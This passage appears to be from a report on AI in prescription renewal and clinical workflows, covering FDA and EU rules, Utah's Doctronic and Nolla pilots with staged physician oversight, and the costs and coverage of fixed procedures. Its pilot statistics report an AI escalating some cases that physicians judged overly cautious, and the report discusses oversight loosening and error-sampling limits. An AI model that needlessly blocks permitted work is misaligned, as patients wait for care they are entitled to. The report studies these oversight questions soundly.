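| 1. Doesn't analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors | Uses one blood pressure reading from a visit | Uses a stream of readings from a glucose monitor |
| 2. Displays or analyzes medical information | Uses symptoms, laboratory results and guidelines | Uses genetic data with no established relevance |
| 3. Supports a health professional's decision | Lists treatment options for asthma | Replaces the professional's judgment, or advises a patient |
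| 4. Lets the professional review the basis for the advice | Shows the guideline and how the patient fits it | Raises an alarm for sepsis, which leaves too little time |

None of the criteria depends on whether the software uses written rules or a language model. However, separating interpretation from execution could make criterion 4 easier to meet. The FDA recommends showing which inputs the software used, which were missing and how its logic applied to the patient. The clinic's system could show a nurse the rule, the fields and the patient's exact words. It would also have to explain how the team tested the model, because a clear rule doesn't help a nurse judge how far to trust the fields the rule uses.

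#### Software that gives one recommendation

The FDA regards a single specific recommendation as a directive, which fails criterion 3. But sometimes only one option is medically appropriate, and adding others to make a list would make no sense. Under the FDA's policy of *enforcement discretion*, the software in these cases still counts as a device, but the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements if the software meets the other criteria.

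A small change can take a product outside this policy:

| Software covered by the policy | Similar software the FDA still oversees |
|---|---|
| Recommends one antibiotic, based on symptoms, hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Estimates the risk of future heart problems | Estimates the risk for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends one course of care for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for sudden back pain after an injury |

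*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, links each exception to a criterion. The antibiotic software fails criterion 1 because it analyzes a signal. The other two fail criterion 4 because the decision is urgent. Clinicians under time pressure are more prone to automation bias, and the FDA gives this as a reason for treating urgent advice more strictly.

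Critics think the policy goes too far. STAT's opinion article *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) argues that many generative tools for suggesting diagnoses or taking medical histories could now reach clinics without the FDA review they would probably have needed before. The criticism has some force for the systems described here, because a clinician can read a recommendation and its reasons without noticing that the model left out a symptom.

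#### Why software for patients falls outside the exemption

Criterion 3 covers only recommendations to health professionals, so the FDA treats software that advises patients or their caregivers as a device. One of its examples is software that calculates a mealtime insulin dose for a person with diabetes. This software fails criterion 3 because the user is a patient, and criterion 4 because the decision is urgent. UpDoc also gives instructions to patients. Software that counts as a device doesn't always go through a full review, because other FDA policies exempt some low-risk software from enforcement.

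Whether the clinic's renewal system is a regulated device could depend on its role, even if the decision table and model stay the same. If it proposed a renewal, showed the basis and left the decision to a nurse, it might meet the criteria for exemption or qualify for enforcement discretion. If it sent the prescription by itself, it would not be supporting a professional's decision and could be regulated as a device.

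### European rules

The European Union has no equivalent of the four-part exemption. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software with a medical purpose is a device. Rule 11 puts software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, and an independent organization called a notified body must assess devices in those classes. A device that contains AI and needs this assessment is also a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, which adds requirements including risk management, automatic record-keeping and human oversight.

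The introduction to the AI Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so the lisinopril table by itself would probably fall outside the Act. The complete system, with a language model in front of the table, wouldn't, so separating the two parts doesn't remove the clinic's obligations. According to *Healthy AI*, a review of 2025 by the law firm Sheppard, the Act also requires the companies behind general-purpose models to document how they developed their models and support the businesses that build on them. That could help a clinic find out what has changed in a new version.

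Under the AI Act's original timetable, most high-risk requirements would have applied from August 2, 2026, with some deadlines in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to August 2028 at the latest for AI in products such as medical devices. A developer should take the dates from the Act as currently amended, because many published summaries still give the original ones. The Medical Device Regulation already applies regardless.

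### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah lets companies test AI services under temporary waivers of state rules. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that neither state nor federal law technically allows AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Doctronic began renewing prescriptions under such a waiver in January 2026. In October, Nolla Health received a waiver to issue initial prescriptions for acne. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) also covers pilots by Legion and August AI.

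Both of the prescription pilots loosen physicians' oversight in stages:

| Review by a physician | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Before each prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Of every prescription, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Of a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | Every week |

The Doctronic figures come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The agreement is titled a draft, but both sides signed it in October 2025. The Nolla figures come from Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

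A summary by the law firm Hooper Lundy, *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), describes Doctronic's first stage as 250 prescriptions in each drug class. But the agreement refers to the first 250 patients "processed through the system", which means 250 in total.

The difference matters because Doctronic's list covers at least nine classes of drugs. If 250 patients were spread evenly across nine classes, each class would have about 28. By the rule of three, if there were no errors among those 28 patients, the error rate in that class could still plausibly be as high as 11%. With 250 patients in each class, the limit would be 1.2%.

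#### How a renewal works

A patient who wants a renewal from Doctronic goes through five steps:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside service.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic's software reads the name, drug and dose.
3. Doctronic checks Surescripts, a network that holds records of prescriptions. If a newer prescription has a different dose, the case goes to a physician.
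4. The AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. The AI either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.

The AI system can renew only drugs on an approved list of about 190, including lisinopril, and it can't start a new medicine or change a dose. Pharmacists see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point.

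#### Early results

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate. For 100 requests, that works out as follows:

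| AI's decision | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 6 |
| Escalate | Appropriate | 19 |
| Escalate | Overly cautious | 9 |

If the AI had acted alone, about six patients in 100 would have received a renewal that the reviewing physician would have delayed. Most of these patients would probably not have been harmed. In an update about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rated the risk in reported disagreements as "minor-to-moderate" at most. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

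Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a higher figure for agreement: at least one physician approved the renewal in 97% of cases. A second physician reviewed a case only when the first disagreed with the AI and wanted more information, so the second review could only raise the figure. Finding out whether the first physicians were too lenient would also require rechecking a sample of the renewals they approved.

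The physicians also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has since started an independent review. The physicians based their judgments on information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a symptom or misrecorded the answer, they might have had no reason to object. Reviewers could check this by reading the full conversations and phoning some of the patients.

#### The dispute over oversight

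On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day, arguing in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician reviewed every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. That is a good answer for the first phase, but it doesn't settle what should happen later.

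The state requires Doctronic to demonstrate "consistent safety" before it moves to the next phase, so reaching 250 patients isn't enough. Seven months into the partnership, it was still in the first phase. The agreement lists measures such as physicians' agreement with the AI but sets no numerical pass mark. A clinic should set its limits before it sees the results, because a team that has spent months on a system may find almost any result acceptable.

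In the second phase, physicians review each renewal soon after it goes out. The state's agreement requires a review of every decision, although Fierce Healthcare describes this phase as a 10% sample. Prompt review matters because the pharmacy can cancel the order if a physician finds a mistake before the patient collects the tablets, whereas a review a week later can only limit the harm.

Sampling in the third phase will miss most rare errors. Even if there are no serious mistakes among the 1,250 patients in the first two phases, a serious error rate of up to 0.24% would still be plausible. At that rate, 1,000 renewals a month would include two or three serious mistakes. A random 10% sample would find one about every four months, and a 5% sample one about every eight.

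A clinic can find more mistakes by deliberately choosing some of the cases it reviews. It could review every message that contains a word such as "faint" or "fell" but has "no" in the symptom field, along with every patient whose blood pressure is just above the cutoff. It would still need a random sample to find the kinds of error that no one has thought of.

#### Missing records and risky drugs

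Critics also objected that Doctronic can operate without a patient's full medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received but lacks blood pressure trends, laboratory results and notes from recent visits. It also acknowledged that the missing information matters most for long-term treatment, the kind the pilot handles.

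The office still advised against requiring the full record. Many clinicians and pharmacists already renew prescriptions without one, and by one estimate 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Under its proposal, Doctronic would encourage patients to share their records or have a free video consultation, and would note the reason if they declined.

The office argued that the drug list reduces the risk because it excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list seems to include some. Lisinopril and metformin are on it, and the memorandum describes a kidney test as relevant to metformin and to blood pressure drugs that leave the body through the kidneys. The office also proposed requiring a recent blood test for chlorthalidone, which is on the list too.

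For three drugs that reduce clotting, the office proposed a fixed set of questions about bleeding, neurological symptoms, other medicines and recent or planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The questions would work as a policy floor, because the AI could no longer renew the prescription after a "yes". They would depend on the AI recording the answers correctly, which is easier with yes-or-no questions than with a free conversation. The office also wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list.

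The memorandum also addresses liability. Doctronic's public terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted Doctronic to delete the malpractice clause and lift the limit for claims about renewals in the pilot. A clinic that buys such a system should look for similar terms, because staged release doesn't determine who pays when a patient is harmed.

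#### Acne prescriptions

Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and most of these are less dangerous than a wrong dose of a heart or blood pressure drug. This reduces the risk of letting it issue first prescriptions, which sounds riskier than renewing old ones. If the AI made no serious errors in the first 100 patients, its true rate of serious errors could still plausibly be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without a serious error, that limit would be 0.6%.

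The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months from the day Nolla makes the service available to customers. It describes the waiver as regulatory relief, not an endorsement of the technology. The state published Doctronic's first results after five months, so it is too early to judge Nolla's pilot in the same way.

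#### How these systems divide the work

Public documents set out what each system may do more clearly than how it decides.

| System | Fixed limits | Who decides within them |
|---|---|---|
| UpDoc | The clinician's plan, including a maximum dose | Software computes the dose; the FDA's summary doesn't explain how the system interprets speech |
| Doctronic | About 190 drugs, three lengths of supply, no changes of dose | A "multi-agent AI system" that applies clinical guidelines |
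| Nolla | A short list of skin treatments | An AI system; the list doesn't reveal whether rules or a model make the choice |

UpDoc comes closest to separating interpretation from execution. Doctronic's agreement describes an AI trained on medical protocols that determines whether a renewal is appropriate. That could mean a model filling in fields for written rules, a model making the whole judgment, or a mixture. A closed list of drugs doesn't show which, because a model can choose freely within the list. Doctronic promises to log every decision point, so regulators may learn more than the public can.

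The division of work affects how much testing an update needs. In a commentary summarized by TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns that companies may significantly change a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic's agreement lets the company use clinical outcomes to further train its AI. One of its founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overly cautious escalations.

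Such tuning might help patients, but it could also turn some appropriate escalations into renewals. The agreement's stages count patients and don't restart when the system changes. If Doctronic changed its AI after 200 patients, only the last 50 in the first phase would provide evidence about the new version. A clinic could instead count separately for each version. If it replaced its model after 900 renewals, a nurse would go back to approving every request until the new model had built up its own record.

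## What the design costs in flexibility and coverage

Fixed procedures trade flexibility for predictability. *Orchestrating Workflows with Declarative Deterministic—Probabilistic Composition* (Gong, 2026) describes the same trade-off in systems where a model writes a program in advance. These systems offer strong guarantees about how the program will run, but they can't adapt during the run.

### Gaps, exceptions and outdated procedures

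The design has a gap in coverage when no procedure fits a request, such as a question about taking lisinopril during a month of fasting. If the system abstains, the patient waits for a nurse.

A missed exception is harder to notice than a missing procedure, because an existing procedure fits the case. Suppose a patient who is dying at home has two tablets left and an overdue kidney test. The lisinopril procedure sends seven tablets and books a blood test. A nurse would probably first ask whether the patient still wants tests.

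The people who write a rule can include the exceptions they know about, provided the record system stores the information needed to check for them. *Lessons learned in the development of process quality indicators for cancer care* gives the example of aspirin, which doctors normally give after a heart attack unless the patient is allergic to it. The developers in *Improving stroke prevention in patients with atrial fibrillation* had to leave out bleeding at the back of the eye, one of the guideline's conditions, because the record system had no code for it. They also expected doctors to have good reasons for departing from the rule, such as a patient's preference or an uncertain diagnosis.

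Exceptions are common in some kinds of care. Scottish general practices could exclude individual patients from quality targets, and *Incentivised chronic disease management and the inverse equity hypothesis* reports how often 793 of them did. The typical practice excluded about 2% of patients from a target for recording blood pressure and 16% from one for testing lung function. These figures include patients who declined care, so they don't show how often the standard care would have been medically wrong.

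A procedure that was right when the clinic approved it can become outdated. If new research shows that patients over 75 need a kidney test every six months, the software will keep accepting 11-month-old tests until someone changes the table. Official guidance can be slow to change too. In *Updated recommendations*, a study of nine updated British guidelines, the median time between versions was 7.2 years. Clinicians can also be slow to adopt new evidence, but some can act on it before a committee updates the guidance.

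### What happens to 1,000 requests

Suppose the clinic's library covers 80% of requests. The system handles 95% of those correctly, passes 3% to a person and gets 2% wrong. It should abstain on every uncovered request, but it forces 10% of them into a procedure that doesn't fit. With these invented figures, 1,000 requests end as follows:

| | Right | Passed to a person | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
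| 800 covered requests | 760 | 24 | 16 |
| 200 uncovered requests | 0 | 180 | 20 |
| Total | 760 | 204 | 36 |

The uncovered requests are a fifth of the total but produce 20 of the 36 errors. The next table shows the effect of several improvements:

| Change | Right | Passed to a person | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 760 | 204 | 36 |
| Coverage rises to 90% | 855 | 117 | 28 |
| System forces 5% of uncovered requests | 760 | 214 | 26 |
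| System forces 2% of uncovered requests | 760 | 220 | 20 |
| Half the errors on covered requests become handovers | 760 | 212 | 28 |
| Coverage rises to 90% and system forces 5% | 855 | 122 | 23 |

Better abstention prevents the most errors and adds little work for staff, since reducing the forced share from 10% to 2% sends them only 16 more requests. Wider coverage mainly saves staff time, because they handle 87 fewer requests.

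Wider coverage may not reduce errors at all. If *c* is coverage, *w* the error rate on covered requests and *f* the share of uncovered requests that the system forces into a procedure, then

$$\text{share wrong}=c\,w+(1-c)\,f$$

Each request that moves from uncovered to covered changes the expected number of errors by *w* − *f*, so new procedures prevent errors only if they go wrong less often than the system forces a match on uncovered requests. With *f* at 2%, raising coverage to 90% would leave the clinic with 20 errors, as before. New procedures may also be less accurate than old ones, because they handle rarer requests and the clinic has fewer messages to test them on. If the new procedures were wrong 10% of the time, the clinic would be back at 36 errors even with *f* at 10%.

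The 760 results counted as right may also include missed exceptions and outdated procedures, because they were counted as right when the software did what the library prescribes. If 5% of those patients needed something different, that would add 38 errors and more than double the total. To find these errors, someone would have to judge the cases without looking at the procedure.

### Coverage in real services

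Few services have measured coverage, but the audit of Belgium's 1733 line by Schoenmakers and colleagues allows a rough estimate. Auditors found no suitable protocol for 23% of the unclear calls, which made up 6.5% of the total, or for 6% of the calls under specific protocols. If the audited calls were typical, about 7.5% of all calls lacked a suitable protocol, so coverage was roughly 92%.

On the same assumption, operators forced about four in five of the uncovered calls into a specific protocol, far more than the 10% in the clinic's example. However, callers given the wrong protocol often still got the right level of care.

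A study at the Mayo Clinic comes closer to the lisinopril procedure. Matulis, Greenwood and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of an Integrated, Clinical Decision Support Tool*, added a checklist to pharmacies' renewal requests for blood pressure medicines. It showed whether the patient had an up-to-date blood pressure reading and the laboratory tests that the medicine required. Only 46% of 19,968 requests met every criterion, but clinicians approved 90%. They must therefore have approved at least 81% of the requests that failed:

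$$\frac{17{,}973-9{,}256}{19{,}968-9{,}256}\approx 0.81$$

Software that renewed only the requests that passed would have left more than half for people. By comparison, Doctronic's AI in Utah escalated 28%.

The clinicians may have had good reasons for so many exceptions, since stopping blood pressure tablets over a late test can do more harm than renewing them. But Matulis and colleagues suspect that busy clinicians gave the requests little attention, and the checklist didn't improve blood pressure control across the practices. A clinic therefore shouldn't treat every approval as evidence that its rules are too strict. It could still cover many of these requests by adding a better option than "renew" or "refuse" to the procedure, such as sending a short supply and booking the missing test.

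### Ways to widen coverage

A model could build new procedures from steps that experts have approved, such as "send seven tablets" and "book a blood test". *CURATE* (2026) describes a system that builds scientific workflows partly from verified modules. In one test, a simulation module contained a fixed value for a setting that was meant to vary, and the system caught the problem only after a run.

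Steps that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Sending a patient seven lisinopril tablets is a sensible stopgap, but a workflow that repeats it every week could keep the patient on the drug for months without a kidney test. Experts can't review every combination in advance, since 20 steps can form 6,840 sequences of three even without repeats. They could instead approve a few combinations and set limits that apply to all of them, such as one emergency supply per patient every six months.

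**Adding procedures from logged failures.** The clinic can group the messages the system abstained on and write procedures for the most common kinds. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends recording failed and inconclusive attempts as well as successes. Each new procedure should get expert review and a version number, and staff should be able to withdraw it. An organization that borrows the procedure has to check that it suits local conditions.

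The log of abstentions leaves out requests that the system matched to a procedure that didn't fit, so staff also need to read a sample of apparently successful runs. As the library grows, more procedures will resemble one another. If the clinic adds a procedure for "dizzy after a dose change", the system might select it for some messages that belong under "dizzy on standing", so the clinic should repeat the selection tests for the old procedures too.

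A less constrained agent could prepare rare cases by reading the chart, looking up guidance on fasting and drafting a reply for a nurse to approve or correct. This would save time on the cases that take longest, but it could introduce errors. Suppose the agent drafts replies to the 180 uncovered requests that the clinic passes to people, and 15% of the drafts contain a mistake. If nurses catch 65% of those, about nine wrong replies still reach patients. The clinic can reduce this risk by having the agent collect the relevant facts and sources without recommending an answer.

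#### Turning repeated agent runs into fixed workflows

If an agent keeps solving the same problem in the same way, engineers can turn its steps into ordinary software. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes how Microsoft's cloud network team does this for network faults. An agent investigates each new kind of fault and needs approval before it changes anything. The system saves successful steps as a template. After enough successful runs, the template becomes a hybrid workflow, in which the steps are fixed and a model only interprets or classifies information. Later it can become a fully fixed workflow with no model.

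| Promotion | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Agent to hybrid | At least 10 successful runs, no safety violations, the same sequence of actions in at least 90% of runs |
| Hybrid to fixed | At least 50 successful runs, at least 99% consistency in the model's classifications, human review of the rules |

Over eight months, the share of runs using fixed workflows rose from zero to about 45%. Another 30% were hybrid, and agents handled the remaining 25%. Agent cost per incident fell by more than 70% while incidents roughly doubled, so total spending on agents fell by about 40% or more.

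The savings fit the token counts that Malik gives. An agent run uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens and a hybrid run 1,000 to 5,000. Taking the middle of each range, the average run at the end of the eight months would use

$$0.25\times 30{,}000+0.30\times 3{,}000=8{,}400\ \text{tokens}$$

The average run would use about 8,400 tokens, 72% less than the 30,000 of a typical agent run. Agents would handle a quarter of the runs and use almost 90% of the tokens, so further reductions depend on how many of the faults in those runs recur.

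These figures come from one organization and an author who works there, and there was no control group. Malik reports that the platform resolves over 90% of common kinds of incident by itself. The companion paper, *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), limits that figure to well-understood failures, while rare and new ones still need engineers.

The promotion thresholds would be too low for a clinic. Ten runs without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 26%, and 50 such runs are consistent with a rate of up to 6%. The system also generates its acceptance tests from earlier successful runs, so the tests can confirm that a new workflow repeats what the agent did, but not that the agent's method was right for other cases. Malik acknowledges that the system could promote a workflow too early, from too few examples.

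Promotion is reversible. After a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, one fixed workflow could no longer read it. The system returned the workflow to hybrid form so a model could interpret the new format, and promoted it again after a series of clean runs. This worked because the failure was obvious. If the update had swapped two numbers without changing the format, the software might have kept running with the wrong values.

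Malik argues that each promotion preserves or improves safety, because fixed workflows are easier to check and reproduce. They are, but they also repeat any mistake their reviewers missed. Such mistakes are easier to undo in networks than in clinics, because the software can test a device minutes after a repair and restore its old settings. A clinic may not hear about a wrong prescription renewal until weeks later, when the patient has already taken the tablets.

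An experiment with simulated phone apps shows how a workflow built from too few runs can fail. In *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) had an agent carry out tasks such as moving an alarm. A second agent read the logs and wrote a fixed workflow that called a model only for steps that needed interpretation. The finished workflows solved all 30 new cases, while the original agent solved 29. A typical run took 0.6 seconds instead of 46 and cost 98 times less.

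With only one log, the second agent produced an alarm workflow that solved 4 of 10 new cases and a music workflow that solved 2 of 10. The agent had treated details of the single example, such as which way to move the alarm, as part of the procedure. Three logs were enough to solve every case. But the new cases changed only the data and used kinds of instruction that already appeared in the full set of logs. A clinic would probably need many more examples to cover the ways patients write.

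### Savings and upkeep

*Separating Intelligence from Execution* (Parmar, 2026) reports even larger savings for the MCP Workflow Engine. A model designs a workflow once, and the engine then runs it without a model. The test task, copying information about a company's servers into a database, took 67 main steps and more than 2,000 calls to other software.

| | Agent every time (estimated) | Workflow engine |
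|---|---|---|
| Tokens to design the workflow | – | 54,000, once |
| Tokens per run | About 1.25 million | About 150 |
| Time per run | 30–60 minutes | About 42 seconds |

Parmar measured the engine's running time but estimated the agent's time and all the token counts. The agent's total of 1.25 million tokens assumes about 600 tokens for each of roughly 2,000 steps. An appendix gives 1.32 million because it counts more types of resource. The estimate leaves out the growing history that an agent rereads at each step, which would raise the total. But a capable agent might write a short script with a loop instead of making 2,000 separate calls, which would use far fewer tokens.

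The engine also has no conditional steps, so it couldn't choose between the actions in the lisinopril table. Parmar recommends leaving such branching to an agent or ordinary code.

The biggest omission is the time people spend checking the workflow before it modifies a live database, and again when the database changes. At a hypothetical price of $2 per million tokens, the engine would save about $2.50 a run, or about $900 a year for a daily task, which could be less than the cost of two days of a senior engineer's time.

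The same omission affects the figures from García-Carrasco and colleagues. Their workflows paid for themselves after 31 to 50 runs, counting only the cost of models. The music workflow cost $0.126 to produce and saved $0.0041 a run. If a person had spent one hour reviewing it at $60, it would have needed about 14,600 runs to break even:

$$\frac{0.126+60}{0.0041}\approx 14{,}600$$

A clinic's savings come mostly from staff time. Suppose a nurse needs three minutes to handle a routine request, and two people each spend two hours a year keeping a procedure up to date. The procedure then has to handle 80 requests a year to save as much time as it takes. A procedure used less often may still be worth keeping if it prevents dangerous mistakes, but it would take more staff time than it saves.

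#### What upkeep involves

Published measurements of the yearly cost of maintaining a procedure library seem to be lacking, even for older rule-based systems. *Implementation of clinical decision support in young children with acute gastroenteritis* reports a one-off cost of €7,000 for developing and introducing a single decision support system. *ESCROW* (2026), on maintaining agents' skills in workflows that follow company policy, reports that each round of improvements uses roughly 100,000 tokens. Neither figure shows how many hours a clinic's staff would need for maintenance each year.

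*An overview of clinical decision support systems* says that maintenance is often neglected and that even the most advanced institutions struggle to keep their rules up to date. Routine technical work can also cause serious faults. Wright and colleagues describe a software upgrade at Brigham and Women's Hospital that included a small change to make the code easier to maintain. The upgrade produced about 859,000 unwanted alerts, some of which recommended mammograms and Pap smears for a healthy two-month-old boy.

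Hospitals can reduce the work by buying content or letting clinicians edit it directly. *How to Develop and Implement a Computerized Decision Support System* describes a Swiss web platform that let clinicians change sets of orders and release them without a long validation process. This keeps content current, but a clinic whose software acts by itself should still run its tests before each release.

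Buying content can mean accepting narrower coverage. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* describes a hospital that switched to a cheaper drug database. The supplier updated it weekly instead of monthly, but it covered fewer medicines and gave no warnings about duplicate drugs or drugs unsuitable for a patient's disease.

### Who waits for a person

An overall coverage rate can hide large differences between patients. Suppose the library covers 90% of requests from three-quarters of the clinic's patients, but only 50% from the rest, who have several illnesses or write in a language the clinic tested poorly. If patients in both groups write equally often, overall coverage is 80%. Of every 1,000 requests, 200 are uncovered, and 125 of those come from the smaller group, so its patients do most of the waiting and probably get most of the forced matches.

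Belgium's telephone line has similar weaknesses. In *Identifying key items to be addressed by non-clinical operators*, eight members of an expert panel thought protocols were missing for older callers, including for falls, sudden confusion and general decline. Schoenmakers and colleagues list language barriers among the reasons for incorrect referrals.

Deprived patients don't always become exceptions more often, though. *The equity dimension in evaluations of the quality and outcomes framework* reviews British evidence on patients whom doctors excluded from quality targets. One study found more exclusions among people with diabetes in deprived areas, but the most comprehensive study found that patients' characteristics explained only 2.7% of the variation. A clinic should therefore measure abstentions, errors and waiting times for different groups of its own patients.

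Automation could shorten the wait for unusual cases, because nurses no longer have to deal with the routine ones, but this depends on staffing. Suppose routine requests take three minutes each, and the 204 in 1,000 that the system passes to nurses take 12. Nurses would need about 81 hours to handle all 1,000 requests without the system, and 41 hours with it. A manager who sees that only a fifth of the requests still reach nurses might keep a fifth of the hours, about 16, and the queue would grow every week.

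Nurses who handle only difficult cases will also look slow if the clinic counts requests per hour. *From exception to insight* raises the same concern about quality measures, which can disadvantage clinicians with complex patients if managers apply them rigidly.

The clinic can limit the harm by ordering the queue by urgency and deadline and telling patients when to expect a reply. The question about fasting can wait a few days if the fast begins next month, but not if it begins tomorrow.
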